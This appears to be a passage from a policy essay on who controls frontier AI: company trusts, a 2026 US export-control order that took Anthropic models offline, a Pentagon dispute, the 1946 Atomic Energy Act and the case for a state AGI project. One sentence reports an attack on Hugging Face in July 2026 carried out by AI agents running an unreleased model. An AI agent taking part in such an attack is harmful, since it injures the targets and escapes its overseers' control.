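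So Anthropic has formalised what happened at OpenAI. If the trust used its power against the founders, the staff would decide the outcome by voting rather than by threatening to resign. That is more orderly, and charitable pledges may favour employees who care about more than money. But it means the trustees can't restrain the company for long if its founders and staff both want to go ahead, and those are the people most likely to share a mistaken confidence in their own model.

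The trustees might also struggle to judge the danger. They are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat is vacant. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke, at least, has more experience than most people in making major decisions in a crisis with poor information.

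Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation has appointed the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can block the release of a model. The power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because most of the agents that carried it out were running a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Orders from Washington

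A government can overrule everyone listed in the table. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required it to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

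The department used existing export-control law, which governments developed for weapons, machine tools and chips, so it didn't need a new act of Congress or a court hearing. Under that law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it. An official could sign such an order without any opinion about AGI, since the reported reason was the models' hacking ability. An earlier version had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

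The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and it had good reason to agree after seeing a rival lose two products overnight. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the government was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

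The Pentagon has used a different power against Anthropic. In February the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which was based on a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

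The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This complicates any safety plan, because a developer that can shut down a misbehaving model can also shut it down during a war. Keeping more control for emergencies therefore strengthens the government's argument for not relying on the company.

Amodei can't object to government intervention in principle. In a public reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he argued "forcefully and publicly" in his June essay for giving the government power to block model releases. A law granting that power could set out the tests, the notice period and a way to appeal. The June order shows how the government can act without such a law.

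### Planning for an order without notice

A developer can't prevent such an order, but it can limit the damage. Anthropic cut off every user of the two models because it couldn't identify which users were foreign. A company that had already verified its business customers could have kept some of them connected, though checking everyone's nationality would be intrusive and would drive some people away. A developer could also prepare to move customers automatically to an older model that the order didn't cover, and write into its contracts what happens when a government withdraws a product.

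Restrictions on the company's own researchers are harder to handle. An order that covers foreigners in the United States can lock a developer's foreign staff out of the model they are building. Managers should know in advance who could run the safety tests and monitoring without them, because losing half of a security team overnight would itself be dangerous.

A company also needs a named executive and a deputy to receive a government order. They should be able to confirm that it is genuine, work out what it covers and carry it out within hours, while lawyers prepare to challenge it. A few employees with security clearances could hear reasons that the government won't put in writing. These preparations cost little, and most would also help with an ordinary sanctions order or court injunction, so a company has reason to make them even if it doesn't expect AGI.

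Customers of frontier AI developers also need contingency plans. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a backup, though they add that this backup is more politically exposed than people assume.

Planning helps a developer least when a government wants to take over the company. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return it less than two months later. If a court ordered the government to return a seized AI developer, the government could still keep a copy of the weights.

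### From the army to a civilian commission

The United States has moved control of a dangerous technology from one authority to another before. The army controlled the atomic bomb project when the Second World War ended. In October 1945 Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, drafted in the War Department, which would have allowed serving officers to run a new atomic commission and imposed harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. Leslie Groves supported the bill, as J. Robert Oppenheimer did at first, but many younger scientists from the project organised, lobbied Congress and helped to defeat it.

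Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It gave the work to a commission of five full-time civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. A committee of military officers could examine anything with a military use and, through their department heads, appeal to the president. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission. Only the president could order the commission to hand bombs to the armed forces. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it, while companies and universities ran the sites under contract.

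The commission took over on 1 January 1947. The legal transfer went smoothly, but the project had suffered during 16 months of uncertainty about its future. Many of the best scientists had left Los Alamos for universities. In April the commissioners told Truman that the country had only a small stock of bombs, none of them assembled. Like OpenAI's directors, the commissioners had full authority over an organization that depended on people who were free to leave.

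The act also restricted the sharing of atomic information so tightly that cooperation with Britain largely ended, despite wartime agreements that most members of Congress had never seen. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar incentive for countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June to build their own, though they think few could afford to train a frontier model.

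The comparison is limited because in 1946 the government already owned the plants, the uranium and the secrets, so Congress only had to choose which officials would control them. A similar commission for AI would have to buy or seize private companies, and Anthropic alone expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Congress also had time to debate for ten months because the United States had no nuclear rival until 1949, whereas American AI developers are only months ahead of Chinese ones.

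### Should the state run an AGI project?

Some people think the government will have to take over AGI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, predicted in an essay that June that the United States would start a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

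Security is a good argument for a single government project. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, and RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably take help from government agencies. The state can vet staff, guard buildings with soldiers and search for foreign spies, although these measures did not stop Klaus Fuchs from spying on the Manhattan Project. A single project could also pause without losing customers to a domestic rival, which would remove one of the main reasons companies give for not stopping. It would also be run by a government that voters can replace, rather than by unelected company founders such as Anthropic's seven.

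The strongest objection to state ownership of frontier models is that it would concentrate too much power. In February 2026 a government that wanted to use Claude without restrictions had to ask Anthropic, which refused. If the state had owned the model, only government employees could have objected. Elections are a weak safeguard against a government that can use the model to watch its opponents or influence the vote.

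The Atomic Energy Commission is a discouraging precedent for a state AGI project. It was responsible for both promoting nuclear technology and judging its safety, and it played down the danger of fallout from its weapons tests. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because these two roles conflicted. Officials running a state AGI project would also be tempted to play down its dangers, and they would work with more secrecy than companies have now and probably without an outside evaluator like METR.

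Another objection, made by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is that a government crash programme would be impossible to hide and would push China to sabotage it or start its own. The programme might also exclude many of the foreign-born researchers American developers depend on.

A civilian regulator that licenses private developers would avoid some of these dangers because it would not have a model of its own to misuse or defend. It could still demand better security and halt a training run. It would need experts who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. The government has already shown that it can withdraw a model in a day, so a regulator would mainly add a published standard for doing so, which companies could prepare for and courts could enforce.
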